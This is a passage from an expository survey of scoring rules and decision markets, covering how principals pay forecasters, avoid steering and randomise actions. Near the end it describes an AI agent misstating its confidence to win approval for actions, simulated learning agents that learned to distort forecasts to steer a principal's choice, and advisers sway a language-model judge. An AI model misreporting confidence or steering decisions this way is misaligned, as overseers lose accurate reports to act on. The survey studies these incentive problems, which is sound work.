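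In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) consider a principal who knows only a set of possibilities for what the agent could learn. He wants the score that gives the strongest incentive to learn in the least favourable of them. Chen and Yu limit an honest agent's expected payment rather than each individual payment, so the logarithmic score is allowed despite its unbounded penalties.

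If the set contains only one possibility, the best G is again a V at the prior. If it contains a few, the best G may have several kinks, which can be found by linear programming. The familiar curved scores are best when the agent can keep collecting small pieces of evidence indefinitely. If the principal knows only that each piece will move the agent's belief by some minimum amount on average, whatever that belief is, he needs G to curve everywhere. The Brier score has the largest minimum curvature that the payment limit allows.

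When the evidence consists of coin tosses, beliefs near 0 and 1 move less than beliefs near 0.5, and the logarithmic score is best. After 98 tosses, an agent whose belief is 0.5 will move up or down by about 0.005 on the next one. An agent at 0.98 will probably move up by only 0.0002, with a small chance of falling by 0.01. Under the Brier score, the next toss is worth a thirteenth as much to the agent at 0.98 as to the agent at 0.5, so the agent at 0.98 is likely to stop gathering evidence. Under the logarithmic score, the toss is worth nearly the same to both.

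Chen and Yu's answer differs from Neyman's because they protect against the worst case. The principal in Neyman's model cares about average error over all coins, so he can accept a weak incentive at some beliefs in exchange for a stronger one at others.

### Searching over time

An investigation that lasts for weeks raises a further difficulty, because finding nothing is also evidence. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, Li and Libgober (2023) consider an expert who searches period by period, such as an analyst checking a company's accounts for warning signs. She can stop at any time, and nobody else can see whether she is working or what she has found.

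Suppose the forecaster starts 80 per cent sure that the company will fail. Each week of searching has a one in five chance of finding proof if the company is going to fail, and no chance if it isn't. After ten weeks without proof, her probability of failure falls to 0.30. A V-shaped score with its kink at 0.8 pays 1 for a correct prediction of survival and 0.25 for a correct prediction of failure. Under this score, a week's search is worth 0.04 at the start and 0.015 after ten weeks without proof. If the kink is at 0.5, the first week taken alone is worth nothing, but an eleventh week after ten without proof is worth 0.06.

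The principal might try to fix this by changing the payments over time. But if payments rose, an analyst who found a red flag in the first week could keep quiet until the tenth, and one who had done no work could wait and then pretend to have searched. Li and Libgober prove that in the best schedule, the payments offered to an analyst who has found nothing never rise. Letting them fall can help because, as she becomes more confident that the company is sound, saying so becomes a safer way to get paid. A lower payment for saying so keeps searching attractive by comparison.

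Often a single scored report at the end works as well as any schedule of payments. Li and Libgober prove this for three kinds of search: those where finding nothing carries no information, those where any finding settles the question, and those where only one kind of finding is possible. Their result covers the search for proof of failure, for which the best score is V-shaped, with a fixed kink somewhere between the extremes.

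A schedule of payments can do better than a single score at the end when findings may point either way and none is conclusive. In a ten-period example with a prior of two thirds, falling payments keep the expert working at costs of up to 0.049 per period, compared with 0.041 for the best single score.

The four models recommend different scores because they assume different decisions, payment limits and aims.

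| Model | What the agent decides | Limit on payments | What the principal wants | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Whether to investigate once | Between 0 and 1 in every outcome | The strongest incentive | V-shape at the prior |
| Neyman | How many coin tosses to buy | Fixed average for a perfect expert | The smallest average error | Depends on the error measure; logarithmic is close for squared error |
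| Chen and Yu | Whether to collect another piece of evidence | Honest agent expects between 0 and 1 | The strongest incentive in the worst case | Brier or logarithmic for many small pieces |
| Li and Libgober | How long to search | Between 0 and 1 in every outcome | The longest search | A fixed score in three cases; otherwise falling payments may do better |

A principal who commissions one defined piece of research and knows what the agent believes beforehand has good reason to use a score that is close to V-shaped. A forecasting platform needs a score that curves everywhere, because its thousands of forecasters start from different beliefs and can always do a little more research. The best score also depends on the form of the question. Liu and Saona describe a model by Fan Wu in which the agent estimates a number and chooses how precise to be. The best rule in that model pays the whole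 budget if the estimate is close enough and nothing otherwise.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

So far the agent has cared only about her average payment. Liu and Saona give an example of what can go wrong if she also dislikes risk. An investor pays an analyst $100 times the Brier score of her forecast for a project, which she believes has a 0.75 chance of success. An honest report earns her $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, an average of $81.25. A report of 0.5 earns her $75 for certain, and she will choose it if she dislikes risk enough.

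Liu and Saona assume that the forecaster values a payment z at −e^(−θz), where a higher θ means a stronger dislike of risk. She prefers the certain $75 to the honest report once θ exceeds about 0.023 per dollar. At that θ, she would accept as little as $26 in place of a 50% chance of $100. A milder dislike of risk also distorts her report. At a θ of 0.01, where she would accept as little as $38 in place of the same chance, her best report is 0.68.

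If the investor knows θ, he can correct the payments. Under exponential utility she wants to make the average of e^(−θS) as small as possible, so he needs to choose payments for which that average is smallest when she is honest. One way is to take any proper score B between 0 and 1 and, with a largest payment of M, pay

S = −(1/θ)·ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θM))·B]

The expression in square brackets equals e^(−θS) and decreases linearly as B rises, so any report that maximises her expected B also maximises her expected utility. With M at $100 and θ at 0.023, the corrected Brier score pays about $81 or $22 for a report of 0.75, depending on the outcome, and a certain $49 for a report of 0.5. She values the uncertain payment as much as a certain $57, so the honest report of 0.75 is again her better choice.

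This correction requires the investor to know θ. Liu and Saona also find that only two kinds of score are proper for every θ, apart from some freedom in what to pay for reports of exactly 0 or 1. One is a payment that ignores the report. The other pays a fixed amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. So with fixed payments and no knowledge of θ, the investor can learn only whether the forecaster's probability is above or below 0.5.

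He can learn the forecaster's exact probability by paying her in lottery tickets. Instead of $93.75, he gives her a 93.75 per cent chance of winning $100. With only one prize to win, anyone who maximises expected utility will want the best chance of winning it, however much they dislike risk.

Dislike of risk can also strengthen or weaken the incentive to investigate. In Liu and Saona's example, research moves an analyst's probability from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, and a V-shaped score pays her 1 for naming the right side. The research is worth 0.25 to her if she is neutral about risk and 0.263 if she mildly dislikes it, because knowing more makes her payment more certain. As her dislike of risk grows without limit, the value falls towards zero, because she comes to care only about the worst outcome, and she might be paid nothing even after doing the research.

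When θ is known, the best score for one investigation is still V-shaped once the payments are converted into utilities, with G's single kink at the prior. If the prior isn't 0.5, this score pays some compensation for wrongly predicting the less likely outcome. Suppose the analyst who starts at 0.2 and might move to 0.5 or 0.1 would accept 0.38 in place of an even chance of 1 or nothing. The best score pays her 1 for a correct prediction, 0.64 if she predicts success and the project fails, and nothing if she predicts failure and it succeeds. The research is then worth 0.128 to her. It would be worth only 0.070 if the investor instead applied the exponential correction to a score that pays 1 for correctly predicting success, 0.25 for correctly predicting failure, and nothing for a wrong prediction. The compensation makes it less risky for her to act on evidence that an unlikely project may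 succeed.

Liu and Saona's best scores have the same weakness as other V-shaped scores: all reports on the same side of the prior earn the same payments. Liu and Saona leave open how best to pay for research when the score must be strictly proper.

### The price of information in a market

A principal can also buy research from anyone willing to trade in a market. In a market scoring rule, the market displays a probability that any trader can change, and each trader receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. When the score is the logarithmic score multiplied by b dollars, market designers call b the liquidity parameter, because a larger b requires a trader to stake more money to move the probability by a given amount.

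It also sets a price for information. If the market shows 0.5 and the analyst's research has brought her to 0.8, she can move the market to 0.8. She gains b·ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47b, if the project succeeds, and loses b·ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92b, if it fails. At her own odds she expects a profit of 0.193b, and by symmetry she expects the same if the research takes her to 0.2. For any evidence, when the market starts at the trader's own prior, her expected profit is

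b × (uncertainty about the outcome before the evidence − average uncertainty after it)

with uncertainty measured by entropy, the average of −ln p over the possible outcomes. The difference is known as the mutual information between the evidence and the outcome. The market therefore pays b dollars for each unit of information, or about 0.69b for each bit, which is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss.

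To make research that costs $300 worthwhile, the principal must set b at about $1,560. He expects to lose $300, and on a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5 he can lose at most b·ln 2, or about $1,080. A trader who has no information and leaves the probability alone earns nothing, unlike under the V-shaped score. But the analyst must be able to afford a loss of about $1,430 if she is wrong, so traders who are poor or dislike risk may stay away.

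Once she has moved the market to 0.8, a second analyst would earn nothing by repeating her research. Independent research of the same quality would earn an expected $197, because it resolves less of the remaining uncertainty. If that research also cost $300, nobody would do it unless the principal raised b to about $2,370.

The market pays for information even when it took no work to get. When a company announces its results, the first trader to react is paid for information that everyone is about to have. The principal can save money by lowering b before the announcement. He must also decide how much he wants to know, because the market pays the same for a bit whether or not it would change his decision.

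## When advice decides which outcome is observed

In the flu example, hospital records would settle both of the epidemiologist's forecasts whatever she reported. But people often ask for forecasts because they must choose between actions, and then they see only the result of the action they chose. The television network with two new shows and one free slot is in this position.

Suppose a company can run one of two advertising campaigns, A or B. It asks an expert how likely each is to meet the sales target, runs the one with the higher forecast, and scores her on that campaign alone. A false forecast about the other campaign does not in itself lower her score, because nobody can check it.

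### Steering the principal towards a predictable action

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, showed how this can ruin an ordinary proper score. In their example one action has a 0.5 chance of success and the other 0.25, and the expert knows both figures. Her score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she reports honestly, the company runs A and she expects 1 + log₁₀ 0.5, or about 0.70. Suppose she instead puts A's chance at 0.2 and reports B's honestly. The company runs B, and she expects

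0.25·(1 + log₁₀ 0.25) + 0.75·(1 + log₁₀ 0.75) ≈ 0.76

Her forecast for B was exactly right, so her record looks spotless, but the company's chance of meeting its target has halved.

The Brier score has the same flaw. It gives her an expected score of 0.75 if the company runs A and 0.81 if it runs B. Under both rules, the honest forecaster's expected score, G, is higher when the chance of success is near 0 or 1, where outcomes are easy to predict, than when it is near 0.5. A campaign certain to fail would therefore give her the highest possible expected score. Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric score avoids the problem. A score is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" changes no payment. Under such a score, an action with a 0.25 chance of success is worth as much to the expert as one with a 0.75 chance, and more than one with an even chance.

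### What a deterministic decision rule rules out

A decision rule is deterministic if the same forecasts always lead to the same action. Othman and Sandholm prove that if the company uses such a rule, no score can make honesty about every action strictly best, even a score that takes both forecasts into account.

Suppose the company would run A whether the forecasts for A and B were 0.5 and 0.25 or 0.5 and 0.1. For honest reporting to have the highest expected payment, an expert who believes 0.5 and 0.25 must expect more from reporting those numbers than from reporting 0.5 and 0.1, and an expert who believes 0.5 and 0.1 must expect the reverse. But the company runs A in both cases, and both experts give A the same chance of success. The two experts therefore expect the same payment from any given report, so they can't rank the reports in opposite orders.

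Switching to another deterministic decision rule doesn't help. With three possible forecasts for each campaign, there are nine pairs of forecasts. To avoid the contradiction, the company could run A for at most one of the pairs containing any given forecast for A, and B for at most one of the pairs containing any given forecast for B. That covers at most six pairs, but the rule has to choose a campaign for all nine. The argument fails only if the company sometimes chooses at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested.

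Othman and Sandholm settle for a weaker standard, which they call quasi-strict properness. The expert must lose if she misstates the chance of success for the action the principal takes, or if she leads him to choose an inferior one. She loses nothing by misstating the chances for other actions, as long as this doesn't change his choice. An honest report is still among her best ones, but the company can infer from her figure for B only that she thinks B is no better than A.

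### Paying more for success

They also construct a score that meets this standard. For the action the principal takes, it pays

S(r, 1) = 2r − r²

S(r, 0) = −r²

This is the Brier score with a penalty of 1 if the action fails. An expert who believes p and reports r has an expected score of p² − (r − p)², so misreporting lowers her expected score by the same amount as under the Brier score. The penalty depends on the outcome and not on her report, so it gives her no reason to misreport her forecast for a particular action. But it gives her a reason to prefer actions that are more likely to succeed, because an honest forecast now has an expected score of p², which increases as p goes from 0 to 1.

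| Score | Expected pay if the company runs A (chance 0.5) | Expected pay if the company runs B (chance 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + base-10 logarithm | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Brier | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Othman and Sandholm's | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Any strictly proper score rewards the expert for recommending the best action if G(p), the expected score for honestly reporting a chance of success p, increases with p. An expert who steers the company to an action with chance p of success can expect a score of at most G(p), which is highest for the best action.

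The remedy fails when a market replaces the single expert. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed running one prediction market for each possible action, taking the action with the best price, and cancelling all trades in the other markets. If each market uses a market scoring rule based on Othman and Sandholm's score, a trader who moves the forecast for the chosen action from r₀ to r earns (r₀ − p)² − (r − p)² on average. The p² term cancels, so the trader earns money for improving a forecast but not for leading the company to a better campaign.

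Suppose the last trader before the decision knows that A's chance is 0.5 and B's is 0.4, while the market shows 0.5 and 0.1. If she corrects B to 0.4, the company runs A, whose price she hasn't changed, and she earns nothing. If she pushes B to 0.51, the company runs B and she expects to earn 0.078. She can also profit by correcting only part of an error. Suppose the market shows A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, but A's true chance is 0.3 and B's is 0.5. If she corrects A fully, the company switches to B and she earns nothing. If she lowers A only to 0.51, she expects to earn 0.046, and the company still runs A, the worse campaign.

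Othman and Sandholm prove that no choice of score removes the incentive to exaggerate how good a worse action is. When B is only slightly worse than A, a trader can get the company to run B by exaggerating slightly, which costs her very little. If B's old price was badly wrong, she earns far more by improving it than she loses by exaggerating.

### Shares in the project

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcomes, and a principal who always follows the recommendation. They show that a Brier score can reward the expert for recommending a bad action. The version of the score for more than two outcomes is twice the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all her probabilities. Suppose the best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, while another action leads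 to a bad outcome for certain. An honest forecast scores 1/m on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. If m is ten, the expert scores ten times higher on average by recommending the bad action.

Their main result is that if a score keeps recommendations honest whatever the expert believes, the only thing it can strictly reward her for revealing about the recommended action's outcomes is their expected utility. Utility here is the principal's own measure of how good an outcome is, such as profit.

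Suppose one project makes $1 million for certain, and another is equally likely to make nothing or $2 million. If an honest expert expected a higher payment for recommending the safe project, she would still prefer to recommend it even if the risky one became a few dollars more profitable on average. A higher expected payment for the risky project would cause the opposite mistake. Her expected payment must therefore be the same for both, and by the same reasoning it can depend only on expected profit. This makes G flat across all forecasts with the same average, so the expert gets no reward for telling those beliefs apart, as with the V-shaped score. An expert who thinks the risky project is a coin toss could report a 98 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of each extreme, and she would expect to earn as much as from reporting honestly.

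A company therefore can't use such a score to learn how widely profits might vary or how likely the project is to bankrupt it. With only two outcomes, the average determines the whole forecast, so Othman and Sandholm could still elicit an exact probability.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every score of this kind amounts to giving the expert shares in the principal's project or selling them to her. If the company gives her 1 per cent of the profits, she wants it to choose the most profitable project, but she has no reason to state the expected profit accurately. If the company sells her shares at a rising price, she buys until the next one costs more than she thinks it is worth, so the number she buys reveals her estimate. Under Othman and Sandholm's score, an expert who reports r buys 2r shares for r² in total, and each share pays 1 if the action succeeds. If she thinks the probability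 of success is 0.5, she buys one share for 0.25 and expects to make a profit of 0.25.

The prices have to be the same for every action, because otherwise she would favour actions whose shares were cheap. She also can't hold a negative number of shares, because she would then profit from recommending actions that fail. This applies to groups of experts too, so unlike an ordinary stock market, a market that guides a company's decisions can't let pessimists sell the company short.

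*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) supplies the mathematics. It extends the theorem about convex functions and their tangents to any setting where the expected payment for a given report is a straight-line function of what the agent privately knows, including auctions with a single bidder. Here the slope of G is the number of shares. Banning negative holdings means that G never slopes downwards, the property that the Brier and logarithmic scores lack.

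Some forecasts remain easy to reward. If the principal will see some private evidence before acting, such as a competitor's prices, he can use an ordinary Brier score to reward the expert's forecast of that evidence, because her recommendation does not affect it.

### What shares cost

If the expert already knows which project is best and has no other interest in the choice, a trillionth of the profits is enough to make her name it. She needs a much larger share if she has to pay for research first. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how large that share should be when the principal doesn't know what research is possible or what it costs.

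Suppose research would raise a company's expected profit by $1 million over its best uninformed choice. An expert who receives half of the gain will pay up to $500,000 for that research. If the research costs her nothing, the company has given away $500,000. If it costs $510,000, she won't do it, and the company misses a net gain of $490,000. A smaller share would increase the largest gain the company could miss, while a larger share would give away more. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that half is the best share in the worst case, and that no other form of contract does better, even one that also scores the expert's forecast.

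With n experts, the corresponding contract gives each one 1/(n + 1) of the gain, so three experts get a quarter each and the company keeps a quarter. This is expensive because the company doesn't know which of them can find anything useful. It can do slightly better if it knows, for example, that two experts can buy the same information at the same price, and that each piece is either essential or redundant. The best contract then gives one expert 40 per cent and the other 20 per cent, although they are identical as far as the company knows. If the company knows that research is cheap compared with its value, it can offer much smaller shares.

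These figures are for a company that wants protection against the worst case. A company with a good idea of what research costs might find a cheaper contract. Shares also expose the expert to losses, because she owes her share of the shortfall if the project does worse than the company would have expected without advice. She may want to withdraw after seeing discouraging evidence, and the contract won't work at all if the law or her savings limit what she can lose. These problems disappear if the company can always decline every project and break even.

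Selling shares at rising prices rewards accurate forecasts, but it can also lead the expert to gather information the company can't use. Suppose she can study only one of the two advertising campaigns. Studying A would move its estimated chance of success from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal odds. The company would run A in either case, since B's chance is 0.25, so the study is useless to it. Studying B would raise B's estimated chance to 0.55 one time in four and lower it to 0.15 otherwise. The company would switch to B if the estimate rose, so the study would raise its average chance of success from 0.5 to 0.5125. Yet under Othman and Sandholm's score, studying A is worth 0.04 to the expert and studying B only 0.013.

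The study of A would be worth nothing to her if she received a fixed share. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, fixed shares are the only scores that keep recommendations honest without ever making irrelevant evidence more attractive than relevant evidence. The company therefore has to choose between rewarding her for a precise forecast and getting her to research only what matters to its decision.

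When there are several experts, the principal would also like to pay most to those whose reports change his mind, as a prediction market does. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that in general he can't. He has to pay the same for two reports that imply the same expected utility, even if one changes his plans and the other gives him no new information. He can instead set each expert's number of shares in advance, based on what he would pay for her information. If one expert's recommendation is final, however, another expert can't influence the choice of action, so the principal can pay her an ordinary Brier score for forecasting the result.

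### Recovering the details of a forecast

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, look for ways to get both a full forecast and good advice. They start with forecasts that change the outcome they predict. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge in Covid-19 cases is above one half, and a surge happens exactly when they don't impose it. Any single forecast then proves false. A conditional forecast gives a prediction for each action, here a surge without distancing and no surge with it, and it stays correct when officials act on it. This works only if the forecast affects cases solely through the officials' choice. If it also frightened people into staying at home, it could be wrong too.

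Even when a correct forecast exists, the expert may have no reason to state it. Boeken and colleagues prove that if there are no limits on how the principal might respond to forecasts, an ordinary proper score doesn't guarantee honesty even about the action he takes. For example, he might choose the less predictable of two actions whenever the forecasts for both are accurate, and the expert would then score better by getting both wrong. The principal therefore needs to commit to a suitable decision rule or change the scoring.

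One solution requires the principal to know that no two actions are close to equal. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and he knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than 0.1. He can pay the expert the utility he obtains plus 0.1 times a strictly proper score that also runs from 0 to 1. If she steered him to a more predictable but worse action, she would gain at most 0.1 from the score and lose more than 0.1 in expected utility. She therefore recommends the best action, and the score gives her a strict incentive to report accurate probabilities for all of its possible outcomes.

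This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which concerns scores that work for every belief, including beliefs that make two actions almost equally good. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might assume a gap for a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign, but someone who is asking an expert about an operation may not know how much better or worse it is than the alternative. If the principal can be sure only of a small gap, the reward for accuracy is small too. With a gap of 0.01 and a Brier score, misstating a probability by 0.1 lowers the expert's expected score by only 0.0001.

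Their other solution removes the reward for predictability directly. The expected Brier loss is the misreport cost plus p(1 − p), a term that measures how unpredictable the action's result is and tempts an expert to steer. If the principal can try the chosen action several times, he can estimate that term from the results and subtract it. With two independent trials y₁ and y₂ of the same action, the loss comes to

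(y₁ − r)·(y₂ − r)

which averages exactly (r − p)². An honest expert now expects to lose nothing whichever campaign the company runs, so she gains nothing by steering it to B. She has no reason to steer it to A either, but a small share in the results would give her one. This would suit a company that can run its campaign in two similar towns. It wouldn't help with a merger, which nobody can carry out twice.

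### Experts who care which decision the principal makes

Experts often have a stake in the decision itself. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low and will otherwise rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and receives a kickback if the mayor rents it. The problem is the kickback rather than a missing outcome, since the mayor learns whether it rained no matter where he holds the ceremony.

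Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 0.4 or higher, the kickback is $500, and he pays the forecaster $400 times her Brier score. Reporting 0.4 when she is certain that it will stay dry costs her only $64, so she will never let him use the park. Boutilier's compensation rule fixes this by paying her a proper score minus her stake in the mayor's decision. If he deducts $500 whenever he rents the hall, this cancels the kickback and leaves her with an ordinary Brier score. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes her report honestly has this form.

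She might refuse to take part. If she believes the probability is 0.5, she expects a score of $300 and a deduction of $500, so on average she pays the mayor $200. If she thinks he will rent the hall anyway without a forecast, she does better by saying nothing and keeping the kickback. The mayor can prevent this by adding a flat fee of $200, so that she expects at least $500 in total for any honest forecast. He could instead pay her $500 if he uses the park and nothing if he rents the hall. She would then have no reason to lie, but she would earn the same whether or not she looked at the charts and reported honestly.

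Boutilier points out that the mayor needn't reveal his threshold beforehand if he promises to deduct her stake in the decision he eventually makes. If he kept the threshold secret but deducted nothing, she would still be tempted to exaggerate, though less strongly. The mayor can combine the same deduction with shares when the outcome depends on the action. It may be cheapest to find an expert who has little at stake or whose interests are close to his own.

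Sometimes the principal can't adjust the payment because somebody else has fixed the score. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a principal who can choose only which reports to approve. In one application, an AI agent reports its confidence that an action will succeed before it gets permission to take it. Suppose the principal wants to approve actions with at least a 0.6 chance of success, the agent receives a Brier score, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the same scale. If the principal approves every report of 0.6 or more, agents with beliefs as low as 0.4 will report 0.6 to get approval.

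The principal should instead set the bar at 0.8. An agent that believes 0.6 would lose (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04, by reporting 0.8, which is exactly what approval is worth to it. Agents with higher beliefs will report at least 0.8 and those with lower beliefs won't, so the principal approves the right actions, although every agent between 0.6 and 0.8 has misreported. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a bar of this kind exists for any strictly proper score, provided that approval isn't worth more than the score an agent would lose by pretending to be certain. A deduction for approval would make the reports honest, but it wouldn't improve the decisions. With either method, the principal has to know what approval is worth to the agent. The model also assumes that the agent is scored even when the principal refuses the action, which is unrealistic if nobody can find out how a refused action would have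 gone.

Shares and deductions both rely on the principal to record the result correctly. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, considers advisers whose reports may also influence how somebody later judges their advice. For instance, a single language model might read bids for a software project, choose the contractor, decide whether the work succeeded and set the payment. A persuasive bid could then affect the verdict as well as the choice. Della Penna shows that honest advice remains best if

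γ > D + 2Lε

where γ is the least an adviser would lose by misreporting if she had no influence over the verdict and no stake in the decision. D is the most she could gain from the decision itself, L is how much her pay can vary with the verdict, and ε is the most by which her report can change the probability of any verdict. Larger payments increase γ and L in the same proportion, so they can outweigh her stake in the decision but not her influence over the verdict. If γ is $20 and L is $100, the guarantee fails once her report can shift the chance of a favourable verdict by ten percentage points, and multiplying every payment by a thousand doesn't restore it.

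## Taking actions at random so that forecasts can be tested

An expert loses nothing by misstating the prospects of a campaign that the company is certain not to run. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues have the principal, here the company, give every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. Economists say that such a decision rule has full support. The principal then divides the expert's score by the probability that the rule gave to the action taken.

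### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

In the advertising example, A has a 0.5 chance of meeting the sales target and B a 0.25 chance. Suppose the company now draws lots, running the campaign with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other one 5 per cent of the time. It divides the Brier score by 0.95 if it runs the favourite and by 0.05 if it runs the other, which multiplies the score by 20. Let s_A and s_B be the expected Brier scores of the expert's two forecasts. If A is the favourite, she expects

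0.95·(s_A/0.95) + 0.05·(s_B/0.05) = s_A + s_B

The chances of running each campaign cancel out of the expert's expected earnings, whatever those chances are. She therefore expects to earn the same amount as if the company could run both campaigns and score both forecasts. Both scores are proper, so she does best by forecasting honestly for each campaign, and she gains nothing by changing which one the company is likely to run.

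If she reports honestly, her expected score is 0.75 + 0.81, or 1.56. If she puts A's chance at 0.2 to make B the favourite, it is 1.47. The lie lowers her expected score by 0.09, the usual penalty for misreporting A's chance by that much, whereas under the plain Brier score it would have raised it.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. But as long as every question has some chance of being marked, the assistant can divide each mark by that chance, and a student's expected mark will be the same as if the whole exam had been marked.

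Choosing actions at random isn't enough if the scores aren't weighted correctly. Chen and Kash give an example in which the principal picks each of two actions with a probability proportional to its forecast, using a score that keeps a single expert honest. In a market based on that score, the current forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7. A trader who agrees with both should have no reason to change them, but she can expect a profit of 0.005 by moving both to 0.75. A trader in a market scoring rule pays the score of the forecast she replaces, and she lowers her expected payment by making the worse action more likely. The next trader who believes 0.8 and 0.7 has no reason to change the forecasts back. Dividing the score by the probability of the chosen action prevents this, because the expected score of the old forecast then no longer depends on how likely the principal is to choose each action.

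### The price of a small chance

If the company pays the expert $100 times her weighted score, she earns $156 on average for an honest report. Nineteen times out of twenty she gets $79. Otherwise the company runs B, and she gets $875 if it meets the target or $1,875 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of her pay is about $350, but it would be $22 if the company could run and score both campaigns.

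The company can reduce the spread of the expert's pay by paying only for improvements on a default forecast. With a default of 0.5 for each campaign, the standard deviation falls to about $100. But her average pay falls to $6.25, and she owes the company $625 if it runs B and B succeeds. Traders in a decision market face similar losses, because the market also pays only for improvements. A risk-averse expert would more readily accept payment in lottery tickets, but the score before weighting could then be worth at most a one in twenty chance of the prize.

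The largest possible payment is $100 divided by the smallest chance given to any action, so it is $2,000 at 5 per cent and $10,000 at 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any score that makes a decision market strictly proper, the largest payment grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. A principal with a fixed budget therefore can't make any action's chance too small. If the score for any action can reach $100 and he has $2,000, each action needs at least a 5 per cent chance. With ten actions, he can give his favourite at most 55 per cent, and with more than twenty he can't afford the scheme.

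The principal also has to take the worse action sometimes. Running B in one decision out of twenty lowers the average chance of success by 0.0125, or $12,500 if meeting the target is worth $1 million. An advertiser may accept that loss, but few patients would agree to the worse of two operations so that their surgeon could test a forecast. And if a single expert already knows which action is best, giving her a share in the results will make her name it, so the principal doesn't need to randomise. Randomising is worthwhile mainly when the principal wants the details of a forecast or forecasts from a whole market.

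Traders may also doubt a promise to randomise. Chen and colleagues imagine a project manager who uses a market to forecast which of two software developers would be faster. After seeing the forecasts, she must still be willing to hire the slower developer if a random draw selects that one, which they call "simply not credible behavior". She can set the probabilities after seeing the final forecasts, as long as none is zero and she uses the same probabilities to weight the scores, but traders still have to believe that she will follow the draw.

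An expert who only partly believes that the company will follow the draw can still gain by misreporting. Suppose the advertising expert thinks the company will ignore the draw half the times it comes out against the favourite. She then thinks the other campaign has a 2.5 per cent chance of being run, but the company still multiplies the score for that campaign's forecast by 20, so the forecast counts only half as much as it should. Her best report puts both campaigns at about 0.33, with B very slightly ahead. She expects to earn about 0.012 more than by being honest, and the company nearly always runs the wrong campaign. An outside body could conduct the draw in public and enforce the result, if the company would accept that.

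The weighted score is also awkward for traders, who have to post large sums in advance or accept contracts whose payout isn't fixed. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang, 2021) adapts the method to markets where people trade securities.

### Simulated decision markets

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tried both kinds of decision rule on simple learning programs. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the payoff of the one chosen. Here a principal picked one of two urns each round, hoping for a "red" urn, in which two thirds of the balls were red, rather than a "blue" urn, in which one third were. Each agent drew a ball, saw its colour in private and revised the forecasts it had received from the previous agent.

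The principal picked the urn with the higher final forecast 90 per cent of the time. Each agent's reward was its improvement in logarithmic score, divided by the probability of picking the urn that was chosen. The agents started with random behaviour and adjusted it towards whatever had been rewarded.

With 3, 5, 9 or 15 agents, the final forecasts soon came close to the best possible forecasts given all the balls. They were about as accurate as those of a single agent that saw every ball. The single agent took longer to learn as the number of balls grew, but the group did not. The principal still found fewer red urns than he could have, because he picked the less promising urn in a tenth of the rounds.

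The researchers then had the principal always pick the urn with the higher forecast. A lone agent still usually learned to be honest. From some starting points, however, it learned to understate its forecast for one urn after drawing a red ball from the other. It could earn money only on the urn it had learned something about, so it wanted the principal to pick that one. Understating would also have earned more after a blue ball, but the agents never learned to do it. A blue ball makes an urn look worse, so the agent would have to understate the other urn's forecast by a lot to change the principal's choice. A small understatement that doesn't change the choice only loses money.

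With three agents, the first learned to exaggerate the chances of both urns, and the other two corrected it. The final forecasts were accurate and the principal chose about as well as under the random rule, but the first agent received most of the payments.

This is encouraging for a principal who would rather not randomise, but it may reflect a weakness in how the agents learned. They made only small adjustments, so they couldn't find a lie that benefits them only when it is large. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that a method that searched more widely might find such lies.

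### Who wants a trial

So far the principal has explored only to keep forecasters honest. He may also want to explore for his own benefit, and whether his adviser agrees depends on how he pays her.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of ten rounds. The safe option succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The new one has a success rate of either 90 per cent or 10 per cent, and both are equally likely. On average it would succeed half the time, so trying it in the first round lowers the expected number of successes in that round by 0.1.

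If the trial succeeds, the probability that the new option is the good kind rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its chance of success in the next round is

0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.82

If the trial fails, that chance is 0.18 and he returns to the safe option. The trial succeeds half the time, and he then gains 0.22 successes in each later round. That is an average gain of 0.11 per round, or 0.99 over nine rounds. After subtracting the 0.10 successes he expects to lose by running the trial, his net gain is 0.89, and slightly more if he keeps learning from later results.

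An adviser with a fixed share in all ten rounds also wants the trial. One who is paid only for the first round will advise against it, since it lowers the chance of success in that round. If her share covers two rounds, she will favour the trial, because it lowers the chance of success by 0.1 in the first round but raises it by 0.11 in the second. An adviser with a 50% chance of being dismissed after each round would still narrowly favour it.

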